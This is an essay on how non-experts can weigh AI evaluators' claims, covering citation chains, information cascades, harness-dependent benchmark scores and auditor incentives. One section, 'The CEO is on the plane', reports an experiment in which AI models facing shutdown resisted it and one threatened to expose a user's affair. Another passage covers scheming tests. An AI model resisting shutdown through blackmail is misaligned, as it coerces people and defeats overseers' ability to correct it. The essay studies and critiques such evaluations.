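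Goldman's third kind of evidence is other experts' assessment of the two experts' competence, including degrees and professional qualifications. This works well for surgeons, but AI evaluation is too young to have qualifications of comparable standing. The minister would mostly have to rely on the two experts' reputations, and on the people who told her about them.

The fourth kind of evidence concerns interests and biases. Alder's income depends on the developer, while Birch may find it easier to raise money if its results are alarming. These interests don't necessarily cancel out. The minister could ask whether the developer can block publication or end the contract, and whether Birch has ever published a reassuring result.

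The last kind is the experts' track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the eclipse arrives on the predicted day. If Birch says a model can break into networks and criminals later use it to do so, a novice can see that Birch was right. Alder's negative finding is harder to confirm, since a year without reported break-ins might only mean that nobody tried or nobody noticed.

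Track records also have to be long to be useful. Suppose that Alder was right about nine of ten earlier models and Birch about seven of ten. If the two were equally good and chance alone had divided the sixteen correct answers between them, a gap of at least two would appear about 58% of the time, so the minister has learned very little from the comparison. Few evaluators have even ten past findings that events have clearly confirmed or refuted.

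Elizabeth Anderson's *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) gives lay people a checklist that she argues an ordinary person with internet access can use. They should check a scientist's expertise in the relevant field, look for signs of dishonesty (such as conflicts of interest or misleading quotation), and ask whether the scientist argues responsibly. Warning signs include refusing to share data without good reason and repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation. Lay people should also find out whether the experts have reached a consensus.

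Anderson's main example is climate change, where the checklist works well because thousands of researchers have studied the question for decades. Only a handful of evaluators may have studied a newly released model, and only for a few weeks, so there is often no consensus to consult. The rest of her list is better at exposing bad experts than at ranking good ones. If Alder and Birch both share their data and answer criticism, both pass, and the list doesn't help the minister choose between them.

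C. Thi Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020) discusses fields where these methods are not enough. A customer who knows nothing about cars can judge a mechanic by whether the car starts. In some fields, though, non-experts have no such test, even through the field's connections to other fields. Nguyen calls these fields cognitive islands and gives moral and aesthetic judgement as likely examples. He warns that people with poor judgement can choose poor experts, whose advice makes their judgement worse and leads them to choose still worse experts. He doesn't think outsiders to these fields are helpless, however.

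An outsider can judge whether a model can break into a network, because she can understand what happened when someone shows her a stolen file. It is much harder for her to judge a claim that a model would never sabotage its users if it had the chance. The behaviour may be rare, the evidence takes expertise to interpret, and she might not see a plain failure until it was too late to help her choose. If the minister already thinks such fears are silly, she may well pick an evaluator that agrees and take its report as confirmation.

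This gives the minister a reason to ask Alder and Birch for more than their conclusions. Before either runs another test, they could agree on what result would show that one of them is wrong, and let a third party watch the test. She still couldn't run the test herself, but she could understand the outcome. If the evaluators can't agree on such a test, as may happen with claims about sabotage, she should be less confident in whichever of them she believes.

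### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Suppose the minister has settled on Alder. She remembers a demonstration in which the model found an administrator's password in a few minutes. Should that memory still count?

Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that an authority's word replaces the believer's other reasons on the question and "is not simply added to them". Her reason is that if the authority is more likely than I am to get the answer right, I do worse by mixing in my own judgement. On this account, the minister should set the password aside once she accepts Alder as an authority.

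Lackey objects that a person who lets an expert's word replace her own reasons has no grounds left for rejecting a terrible claim. In her example, a pastor who is usually reliable tells a believer that women are inherently inferior to men. If his word replaces her other reasons, she could be justified in believing him. Lackey instead treats an expert's word as a very strong reason that the hearer adds to her others. A defender of replacement could answer that the pastor has no authority on that subject, or that his saying such a thing is evidence that he has none. But the believer would probably reach that conclusion by using the reasons his word was supposed to replace.

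With a single expert, the choice makes less difference than one might expect. Suppose that Alder is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, that the minister is right 60% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that both answers are equally likely at the start. If she disagrees with Alder and adds her own judgement to its report, the probability that Alder is right falls from 90% to about 86%. She should still side with Alder, but with slightly less confidence, which could matter if a mistake would do serious harm.

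The difference is larger with two experts. If Birch is also right 90% of the time, errs independently and contradicts Alder, their reports cancel out. Someone who adds the reports to her own reasons is left with her own 60%, which is weak but better than chance. If she had let Alder's word replace her reasons, she would have nothing left to break the tie. Zagzebski's principle seems to suit a believer with one clear authority, which the minister doesn't have.

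Adding risks counting the same reason twice. If Alder's staff took the password demonstration into account in their report, the minister shouldn't subtract anything further for it. If they never heard of it, her memory of it is new evidence. She can ask them whether they considered it, and if they give a reason to dismiss the demonstration, she can ask Birch whether that reason is good.

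## What happens to a finding as it is cited and repeated?

The claim that the model stayed below the developer's danger threshold for break-ins reached the minister through five links. If each link has a 0.95 probability of being sound and the links fail independently, the probability that all five are sound is 0.95^5, or about 0.77. With ten links, it would be about 0.60.

The chance that the claim is true is higher than 0.77, because a claim can be true even if somebody made a mistake in passing it on. For example, if the script overlooked one successful break-in, the true count would be 4, not the 3 given in the system card, but still well below the danger mark of 10. If claims that come through a broken chain are true half the time, the overall chance is about 0.89.

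Whether the links fail independently matters less than how reliable each one is. If each of five links has a 0.95 chance of being sound, the chance that all five are sound is 0.75 if no two ever fail in the same chain, and 0.95 if they always fail together. The 0.95 for each link is an invented figure, and a less reliable link would change the result more. With four links at 0.95 and one at 0.70, failing independently, the chance that all are sound is about 0.57. Making the four good links perfect would raise it to 0.70, while bringing the weak one up to 0.95 would raise it to 0.77. Someone with time for only one direct check would do best to check the link she trusts least, even if another is easier to reach.

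### One check reported twice

Each added link weakens a claim, but agreement between independent sources strengthens it. Suppose the minister starts out undecided, and Alder and Birch, who are each right 90% of the time, both report that the model cannot break in. If their errors are independent, the chance that they are right is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or nearly 99%. If Birch only read Alder's report and repeated its conclusion, the chance is still 90%.

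Most pairs of sources fall in between. Suppose that half of each evaluator's errors come from a mock network they both rent from one contractor, and that whenever it misleads one, it misleads the other. Their agreement would then raise the chance to only about 94%. Adding more evaluators on the same network would not help. If twenty of them all agreed, the chance would drop to about 87%, lower than for Alder alone. Twenty evaluators making their own mistakes would probably include at least one dissenter, so unanimous agreement suggests that the network has misled them all.

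Repetition is useful only for confirming what a source says. If two journalists read the system card separately and both write that the model completed 3 of 40 break-ins, the minister can be confident that the card gives that figure. But ten newspaper reports based on the card are no better evidence about the model than the card itself.

### A hundred approvals and two tests

Agreement can be weak evidence even when everyone has evidence of their own. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can happen among rational people. In an informational cascade, people can see what others decided but not why, and their best choice is to copy those decisions and ignore their own evidence.

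Suppose a hundred ministries decide in turn whether to approve a model that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each runs a small test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. The test results are kept private, but everyone can see which ministries have approved it.

1. The first ministry's test comes out well, so it approves.
2. The second ministry infers that the first had a good result. If its own test also comes out well, it approves. If not, the two results cancel out, and it tosses a coin.
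3. The third ministry sees two approvals. Even if its own test comes out badly, it calculates that the model is about 57% likely to be safe, so it approves whatever its test showed.
4. The fourth ministry knows that the third would have approved in any case, so it learns nothing from the third approval. It is in the same position as the third and also approves, as do the remaining 96.

An observer sees a hundred ministries agree, but only the first two ministries' tests influenced the outcome. In about 27% of the cases that begin with two approvals, the second ministry got a bad test result and approved only because of a coin toss. The hundred approvals then rest on one good result and one bad one, which cancel out and provide no evidence.

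For tests that are right with probability *p*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, give the chance that the crowd settles on the right answer as

*p*(*p* + 1) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²)).

At *p* = 0.7 this is about 75%, only slightly better than the 70% any ministry would get from its own test. If the ministries had published their results, the last to decide could have followed the majority of the tests and been wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

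Putting a more reliable ministry at the front of the queue can make matters worse. If its test is even slightly better than everyone else's, the second ministry should copy its decision immediately, and everyone then depends on one test. The 2021 survey reports that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, avoided this by voting from most junior to most senior. Overconfident people can also help those who come after them, because they act on their own evidence and so reveal it.

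Cascades are also fragile. If somebody published one bad result after the second approval, the third ministry would go back to relying on its own test. This may explain why opinion sometimes shifts suddenly on little new evidence. The survey's real cases include patients who turned down good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

The model leaves out the reasons people usually give for their decisions. Scientists in particular publish their data, which in the model solves the problem. But this works only if later scientists read the data and take account of the results they don't like.

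### A protein in the muscle

Many specialists in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, believed that β-amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, builds up abnormally in patients' muscle fibres and damages them. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Steven Greenberg (2009) examined how they had come to believe this. He collected all 242 English-language papers in the PubMed database that addressed the claim and traced the 675 citations used to support statements about it.

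Ten of the papers he compared reported original data bearing on the claim. Four supported it, all from the same laboratory, and two of those probably described mostly the same data without citing each other. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total and found no affected fibres in 28. The other seven patients had at most five affected fibres, in biopsies that typically contain thousands.

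The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, about fifty each, and the six critical papers received the other 6%, about two each. Other authors didn't mention the critical data, though nobody had refuted them, and the laboratory behind the supportive papers also ignored results of its own that weakened the claim.

Many authors cited reviews instead of data. Greenberg counted the paths that supportive citations formed between papers and found that 95% of them passed through four review articles by one research group. The reviews contained no new data on the claim, but each additional citation made the claim look better established, an effect Greenberg calls amplification.

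The wording also changed as the claim was repeated. One paper suggested that the protein deposits "may represent early changes", and later papers cited it for the claim that the deposits do come before other damage. Of 37 citations about this timing, nine were to papers that didn't address it. Three papers cited another laboratory's results as confirmation, although that laboratory had found no protein in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two.

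Greenberg then looked at nine grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and found biased or invented support in eight. He suspects a cascade, in which many authors never knew about the critical data and had good career reasons to repeat the accepted view. To test how much the missing citations mattered, he simulated a literature in which every author who cited supportive data also cited the critical data available at the time. In this simulation, five of the six neglected papers became as authoritative as the supportive ones.

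Greenberg did no experiments to test the claim, so his study shows only that specialists believed it more firmly than the published evidence warranted. It also covers only one claim and relies on his interpretation of what each author meant, although a colleague checked 17% of the papers. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar pattern in the literature on removing bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, where authors who favoured the operation mostly cited one another. But *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* found that papers on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, were only 1.5 times as likely to be cited if they reported harm. Greenberg found an imbalance of more than twenty to one, so his case is probably extreme.

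### Looking up the reference

Other researchers have measured how often a single citation misrepresents its source by comparing statements in medical journals with the sources they cite. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 such studies, covering about 32,000 statements. An estimated 16.9% of the statements misrepresent the source in some way. About half of these errors are minor, such as writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In the other half (8.0% of all statements), the source doesn't support the claim at all.

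The studies disagree widely, and the error rate in a new one could plausibly fall anywhere from 5% to 46%. The rate hasn't improved since researchers began measuring it in the 1980s. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) reported a higher rate, 25.4%, but the difference comes from the method of counting. The new method gives 17.0% for the old studies.

If each of five successive citations had an 8% chance of a serious error, all five would be sound only 66% of the time. The figure for the minister's chain was 77% because it assumed each link was 95% reliable, which may have been too high for this kind of link. The 8% rate is for medical authors, though, and the rate for AI developers and journalists would have to be measured separately.

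Some AI papers now cite work that doesn't exist. Language models sometimes invent references when researchers use them to search the literature or format a bibliography. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and confirmed at least 100 invented references in at least 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted. GPTZero sells the detection tool it used, so it benefits if people worry about invented references.

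Goldman (2026) reported the finding in the Fortune article *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, and *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) sorts a hundred invented NeurIPS references into types. Both appear to rest on GPTZero's one scan, but a reader who came across all three might think three groups had found the problem separately.

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) independently examined every paper from three conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that does not exist, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. A feature in Nature (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers from three computer-science conferences, in which the share with a suspect reference rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025. This is probably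 the same study rather than a second one confirming it, since both appeared in January, both cover three conferences, and their totals are consistent.

An invented reference is about the easiest error in science to catch, because anyone who looks for the cited paper will fail to find it. Some coauthors and reviewers of papers with invented references evidently never looked. The experiments in those papers may still be sound. But if nobody noticed that a cited paper did not exist, probably nobody checked whether the real papers in the same list support the claims they are cited for.

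### Five sentences about hospital patients

A citation can also mislead when the source exists and its figures are correct. In 1980 the New England Journal of Medicine published a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick that reported a low rate of addiction among 39,946 hospital inpatients. About a third of them had received opioid painkillers, as Becker and Fiellin (2017) note. The finding concerned people in hospital, where staff control the doses, so it provided little evidence about addiction in patients who take the pills at home for months.

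Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017) reviewed all 608 citations of the letter up to March 2017. Of these, 72% used it as evidence that addiction was rare among patients treated with opioids, and 81% did not mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital. That was the most important condition on the finding, and readers who relied on a citation that dropped it, even one directly to the letter, had no way of knowing it had existed. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* points out that citations more than doubled in 1996, the year the opioid OxyContin came on the market.

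The citation count shows that hundreds of authors presented a finding about one group of patients as a finding about patients in general, and that their reviewers allowed it. It doesn't show how much harm the letter did. Some doctors may have prescribed opioids without ever hearing of the letter, and OxyContin's manufacturer had other ways of persuading them. In 2007 the company and three of its executives pleaded guilty to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction.

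### Two scores on the same day

An AI test result can be separated from its test conditions within hours, as people repeat the score without saying how it was obtained. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with one test harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model. It determines, among other things, what the model can remember from one move to the next.

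ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its models to preserve their hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much reasoning the model does. At the maximum setting, the model scores 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At the third-highest setting, the scores are 54.8% and 99.9%.

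OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained why the harness matters so much. The official harness discarded the reasoning of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

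Neither of Astra's scores is wrong. If the minister's tax authority would run the model with OpenAI's memory features, the higher score is closer to the performance it would get. Someone comparing models from several developers needs the lower score, because it comes from the same test conditions as the other models' scores.

The sentence announcing the 99.9% score in OpenAI's launch post doesn't mention a harness. Many outlets then compared that score with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage did this. On the Standard harness, the comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. A careful reporter could have got this right on launch day. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*,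 put both conditions in the headline, and the blogger Simon Willison also gave both scores.

Smaller details also changed. According to The Next Web, the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave the score as 98.6%, which matches the adapter result at the maximum setting. François Chollet of ARC Prize posted the Standard score as 66%.

The Japanese edition of OpenAI's launch post quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that Astra beat a human baseline set by OpenAI. ARC Prize actually set the baseline, by testing about 500 members of the public. Presumably Kamradt said "our baseline" and the translation attributed it to OpenAI. The error makes the claim look weaker, because a Japanese reader would think that OpenAI had set the baseline for its own model.

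### The CEO is on the plane

In May 2025 Anthropic published an experiment that gave AI models access to a fictional user's emails. The emails revealed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. All the models tried to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. News outlets around the world reported the story, and it came up in Congress.

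Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that most of the coverage failed to stress that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly to get it. Aengus Lynch, the lead author, said that if a model decided to email the chief executive for help, they added a line to its instructions saying that he was on a plane and out of reach. They kept closing off options until the harmful one looked best. Lynch doesn't accept that they told the model to blackmail anyone, because it could always have recognised the act as harmful and let itself be replaced.

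The experiment supports the claim that some models can resort to blackmail when nearly every other way of avoiding a shutdown is closed. That is worth knowing, and Lynch says the team wanted a shocking demonstration to educate people about the risk. But the experiment doesn't measure how often a model would do this in ordinary use. A newspaper reader who learned only that an AI system "resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed" would probably think this is how the system normally behaves.

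Evan Hubinger, another of the researchers, replied that Anthropic had put the artificial set-up "extremely front-and-centre" in everything it said about the work, and that researchers aren't necessarily to blame when others misread them. He has a point, since the 1980 letter also stated where its patients were. But a team that designs a demonstration to be as shocking as possible can expect people to repeat the shocking result more widely than the conditions that produced it.

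Sceptics have also dropped qualifications when repeating findings. In a July 2025 report, the UK government's AI Security Institute criticised many tests for scheming, which check whether a model will secretly work against the people using it. It said that the tests often relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, the comparison runs that can rule out an innocent explanation. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed the report showed that such evaluations were based on "a flawed methodology". But the institute had written that not every criticism applied to every paper, and it had singled out one paper, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and colleagues, for its strong control condition. It had also said that it wanted more rigorous methods because it took the risks seriously.

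## What gives scientists and auditors a reason to report truthfully?

Greenberg suspected that many authors repeated the accepted view of β-amyloid because doing so helped their careers. Scientists are rewarded for a finding mostly with recognition, meaning the esteem of colleagues and the jobs, grants and prizes that follow from it. They seldom earn money from the finding directly. By long custom, nearly all the recognition for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first, even if a rival publishes only a month later. Philosophers and sociologists call this the priority rule.

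The rule gives scientists a reason to publish, because an unpublished finding earns them nothing. This helps anyone who relies on science, since other people can then examine the findings. Some philosophers have argued that the rule also leads scientists to work on the right problems.

### Ten scientists and two methods

Philip Kitcher made this argument in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), using the example of chemists who must choose between methods for finding the structure of an important molecule. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that ten chemists can each use method A or method B, that exactly one of the methods can work, and that everyone thinks there is a 60% chance it is A. Each chemist who uses the right method has a 30% chance of finding the structure.

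If each chemist picks the method more likely to work, all ten choose A, and the chance that somebody finds the structure is 0.6 × (1 − 0.7^10), or about 58%. A planner would send six to A and four to B, raising the chance to about 83%.

Chemists who care only about being first come close to the planner's result without a planner. With all ten on A, each has about a 6% chance of winning the race, while someone who switched to B would have a 12% chance. They keep switching until seven are using A and three are using B, when nobody gains by moving. The chance of success is then about 81%. (Chemists who cared only that somebody found the answer, and who could coordinate, would do slightly better still.)

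In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens argues that the first person to make a discovery should get all the credit because society benefits mainly from the first discovery. Rewarding the second would reward something of little value. In the example of the ten chemists, if everyone who found the structure earned full recognition, each chemist would have an 18% chance of a reward using method A and a 12% chance using method B, so all ten would go back to A.

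However, everyone can tell whether the chemists have the structure. In much of science and most AI evaluation, it is harder to tell whether someone has succeeded.

### Six studies a year

Remco Heesen is less optimistic in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable* (2018). In his model, a scientist chooses how fast to work. Working faster gives her more results to publish, but each is less likely to be reproduced when others repeat the study, and her colleagues can't tell at publication which ones will be.

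A simplified version shows the problem. Suppose she completes *λ* studies a year, each with a probability *p* of being reproducible, and that *p* falls as *λ* rises. A reproducible result earns her 1 unit of recognition. An irreproducible one earns *r* on average, because colleagues expose some of these results but not others. Her yearly payoff is

*λ*[*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)].

With *r* at 0.5 and three possible speeds, invented figures give:

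| Studies a year | Chance each is reproducible | Reproducible results a year | Her recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 1.9 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 80% | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 50% | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The scientist in this example does best with six studies a year. Her colleagues would be better off if she did four, because they would get slightly more results that can be reproduced and far fewer false leads. She isn't committing fraud and may not think of herself as careless. Six studies serve her better than four whenever an irreproducible result earns more than about 9% of the recognition of a reproducible one, so catching most of the bad results might not be enough to slow her down.

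Results that don't replicate still seem to earn scientists a good deal of recognition. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined papers that large replication projects had tested in psychology, economics and general science. Papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated, and only 12% of the citations made after the failure acknowledged it. Citations are an imperfect measure of recognition, but an author whose paper keeps being cited after it fails to replicate probably hasn't lost much.

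The priority rule makes this worse, because a scientist who takes an extra year to be sure may find that someone else has published first. Heesen thinks the usual proposed reforms won't fully solve the problem. His argument is weakest in fields where others immediately build on a new result and quickly notice if it is wrong, since *r* is small there. An AI evaluator who has to report by a model's release date also trades care against speed, but the developer sets the deadline.

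### Lying for the truth

Hardwig would say that scientists need good character as well as good incentives. The kind of character matters, because Liam Kofi Bright argues in *On Fraud* (2017) that wanting people to believe the truth can itself motivate fraud.

A scientist can falsify data because she sincerely wants her colleagues to believe the truth. Suppose she is 95% sure of a theory, and an experiment that gives the right answer 80% of the time contradicts it. She should now be about 83% sure, so she still thinks the experiment was probably wrong. Her colleagues, who started out undecided, will think the theory 20% likely if she reports the result honestly and 80% likely if she reverses it. The second figure is much closer to what she believes.

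Her colleagues lose the evidence that could have shown them she was wrong, as she would be about one time in six. Bright concludes that we shouldn't expect to prevent fraud by urging scientists to care more about truth. Someone who refuses to lie whatever the consequences would report the result, but out of honesty rather than love of truth. The same danger could arise in AI safety, where an evaluator may be certain that a model is dangerous and a developer's staff equally certain that it isn't.

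Kevin Zollman's *The Credit Economy and the Economic Rationality of Science* (2018) uses an economic model to compare scientists who want truth, recognition or both. Those who want both do best in many situations, but not all. A scientist who wants only truth might do worse because she gains as much when someone else makes the discovery, so she is tempted to leave the work to others, like the readers in the volunteer's dilemma. A scientist who wants only recognition does the work, but gains as much from a false result that nobody catches as from a true one.

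### Who gets anything for checking?

Under the priority rule, a scientist who repeats a published experiment gets little credit because someone else did it first. Matthew Makel, Jonathan Plucker and Boyd Hegarty estimated in *Replications in Psychology Research* (2012) that only about 1% of the papers in leading psychology journals since 1900 were replications. Psychologists have run many more replications since then, but confirming a colleague's result is still unlikely to make a scientist famous.

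Refuting a well-known result brings recognition, which gives checkers a reason to look hard but also to exaggerate minor faults. AI evaluators may have the same incentives. METR became much better known after it helped investigate how OpenAI's agents (AI systems that work on their own for long periods) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its finding that Anthropic was probably right about low risk from automated research attracted far less attention.

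Auditors, unlike scientists, earn a fee for checking whatever they find. The trouble is who usually pays it.

### Chimneys in Gujarat

The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants that could pollute heavily to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The regulator licensed the auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with the regulator and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

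The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. Engineering-college staff went back to a random sample of the plants soon afterwards and measured the same chimneys and drains again. Auditors knew this could happen.
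4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

The researchers also had staff re-measure pollution at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

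Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as a legal one. Some firms audited plants in both groups during the same period, and they reported much more accurately at the plants in the new system, so the auditors' character can't explain the difference. Hardwig may still be right that every system needs people of good character, but this one made reporting much more accurate without replacing the auditors.

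Plants in the new system also polluted less by the end of the experiment, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much plants typically differ from one another). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator once it had accurate reports.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't cleanly separate their effects. The pool might have had little effect without the repeat measurements. The experiment also ran for only two years, and with more time plants might have found ways to bribe auditors they hadn't chosen.

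### What carries over to AI

An evaluator who has found something embarrassing can report it or soften it. Reporting it raises the chance of losing future work worth *V* to the evaluator by some amount *d*. Softening it carries a chance *c* that somebody finds out, which would cost the evaluator *R* in reputation and penalties. Honesty pays when

*cR* > *dV*.

Suppose future work is worth 10 to an evaluator, a critical report makes losing it 30% more likely, and being caught softening a report would cost 40. If 5% of softened reports are exposed, the evaluator expects to lose 2 by softening and 3 by reporting honestly. Random repeat checks that raise the chance of exposure to 20% increase the expected loss from softening to 8. Having someone else assign and pay the evaluator instead reduces the expected loss from honesty to almost nothing. The Gujarat researchers used both repeat checks and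 independent assignment and payment.

Paying auditors from a pool would work for AI in much the same way. Random assignment is harder because it needs several auditors who can do the same job, and only a handful of organisations can assess the most capable models. METR, one of them, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). A random draw from four or five specialist groups is possible, but it might send a biology group to examine a model's hacking skills.

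Repeat checks suit test scores, provided the developer keeps a snapshot of the tested model. They are less useful for judgements, such as whether the risk of sabotage is "very low", because evaluators can't be paid for accuracy when nobody knows the right answer. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish a plant, but a more honest report about an AI model may change little if nobody who reads it can make the developer act.

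### Refusing the money

METR deals with the problem by not taking developers' money. Its website says that it relies on donations, has accepted no funding from AI companies, and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. The rule on employees has tightened since an earlier fundraising post, in which METR's founder Beth Barnes wrote that it was open to gifts from them, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half its funding. METR was also not paid for the Hugging Face investigation. CNBC reports that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

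A developer can withdraw free computing and access to its models as well as money. METR uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it assesses, which Barnes listed among its conflicting incentives, and it also needs those companies to give it access. *V* in the inequality above includes that access, which may be worth more than any fee to an organisation whose whole purpose is to examine these models. METR's refusal of payment therefore makes *V* smaller but can't bring it to zero.

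AEF-1 is a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 can't address developers' use of future access as leverage, and that it also misses pending job offers and donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his satirical example, a developer offers an evaluator a job at four times his salary in the middle of the evaluation. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has much the same reason to report favorably on it as one who hopes for another contract.

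The donors are harder to assess. Critics including David Sacks have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats a Substack writer's claim, which the site says it did not verify, that METR's funding traces back to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose foundation holds Anthropic shares. Neither of the two grant-makers in the claim appears on METR's published list of donors. But the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds without identifying their original donors, so an outsider can't use it to settle whether the claim is true. A full list of donors and their shareholdings would settle it.

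Other evaluators accept more industry money and disclose it. The nonprofit Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows it to charge developers for evaluations, although it says it has never done so, and bars funding that gives the funder editorial control. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, as unrestricted donations. Those donors may be the people most worried about AI and least likely to want a flattering report, but they may also own a lot of stock in their employers. Epoch AI, a research group that tests models and tracks the industry, lists xAI and Anthropic as paying clients, xAI for model evaluations and Anthropic for a small pilot. It also lists METR, which paid it to help build a software-engineering benchmark, so a reader who treats Epoch AI and METR as wholly separate sources should check whether both use that benchmark.

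Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but they need to know by how much, and hardly anyone has measured this for AI evaluators. The Gujarat researchers could measure it for auditors because they could compare the auditors' readings with repeat measurements from a sample of the plants.

### A business partner as evaluator

In September 2026 Anthropic took nearly the opposite course from METR. It chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work. An embedded evaluator is an outside organisation whose staff work inside the developer with access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business Faculty will lead the work, which includes trying to make models misbehave and testing their safeguards.

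The announcement says each company "expects to invest at least $1 billion" in building capacity over five years, but it doesn't say how much of Anthropic's investment would go to Accenture, so the figure shouldn't be read as a fee.

Accenture, Faculty's parent company, was already in business with Anthropic. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is also the largest customer for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty found Claude unsafe for companies to use, it would be criticising a product that its parent helps companies use.

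On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what makes an embedded evaluator "meaningfully independent". Their minimum conditions, quoted in AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that no payment or reward should depend on what it finds.

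Accenture appears to fail the letter's condition on other business because of its 30,000 trained consultants, but nothing public suggests that it fails the other two conditions. Its fee is acceptable under the letter's terms, since the signatories did not ask evaluators to refuse payment altogether, as METR does. The Gujarat auditors also took fees under both systems.

Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, is the usual cautionary example of an auditor with a conflict of interest. It overlooked signs of fraud, and Enron's collapse in 2001 wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. But we can't infer from one case how often auditors with consulting contracts overlook problems.

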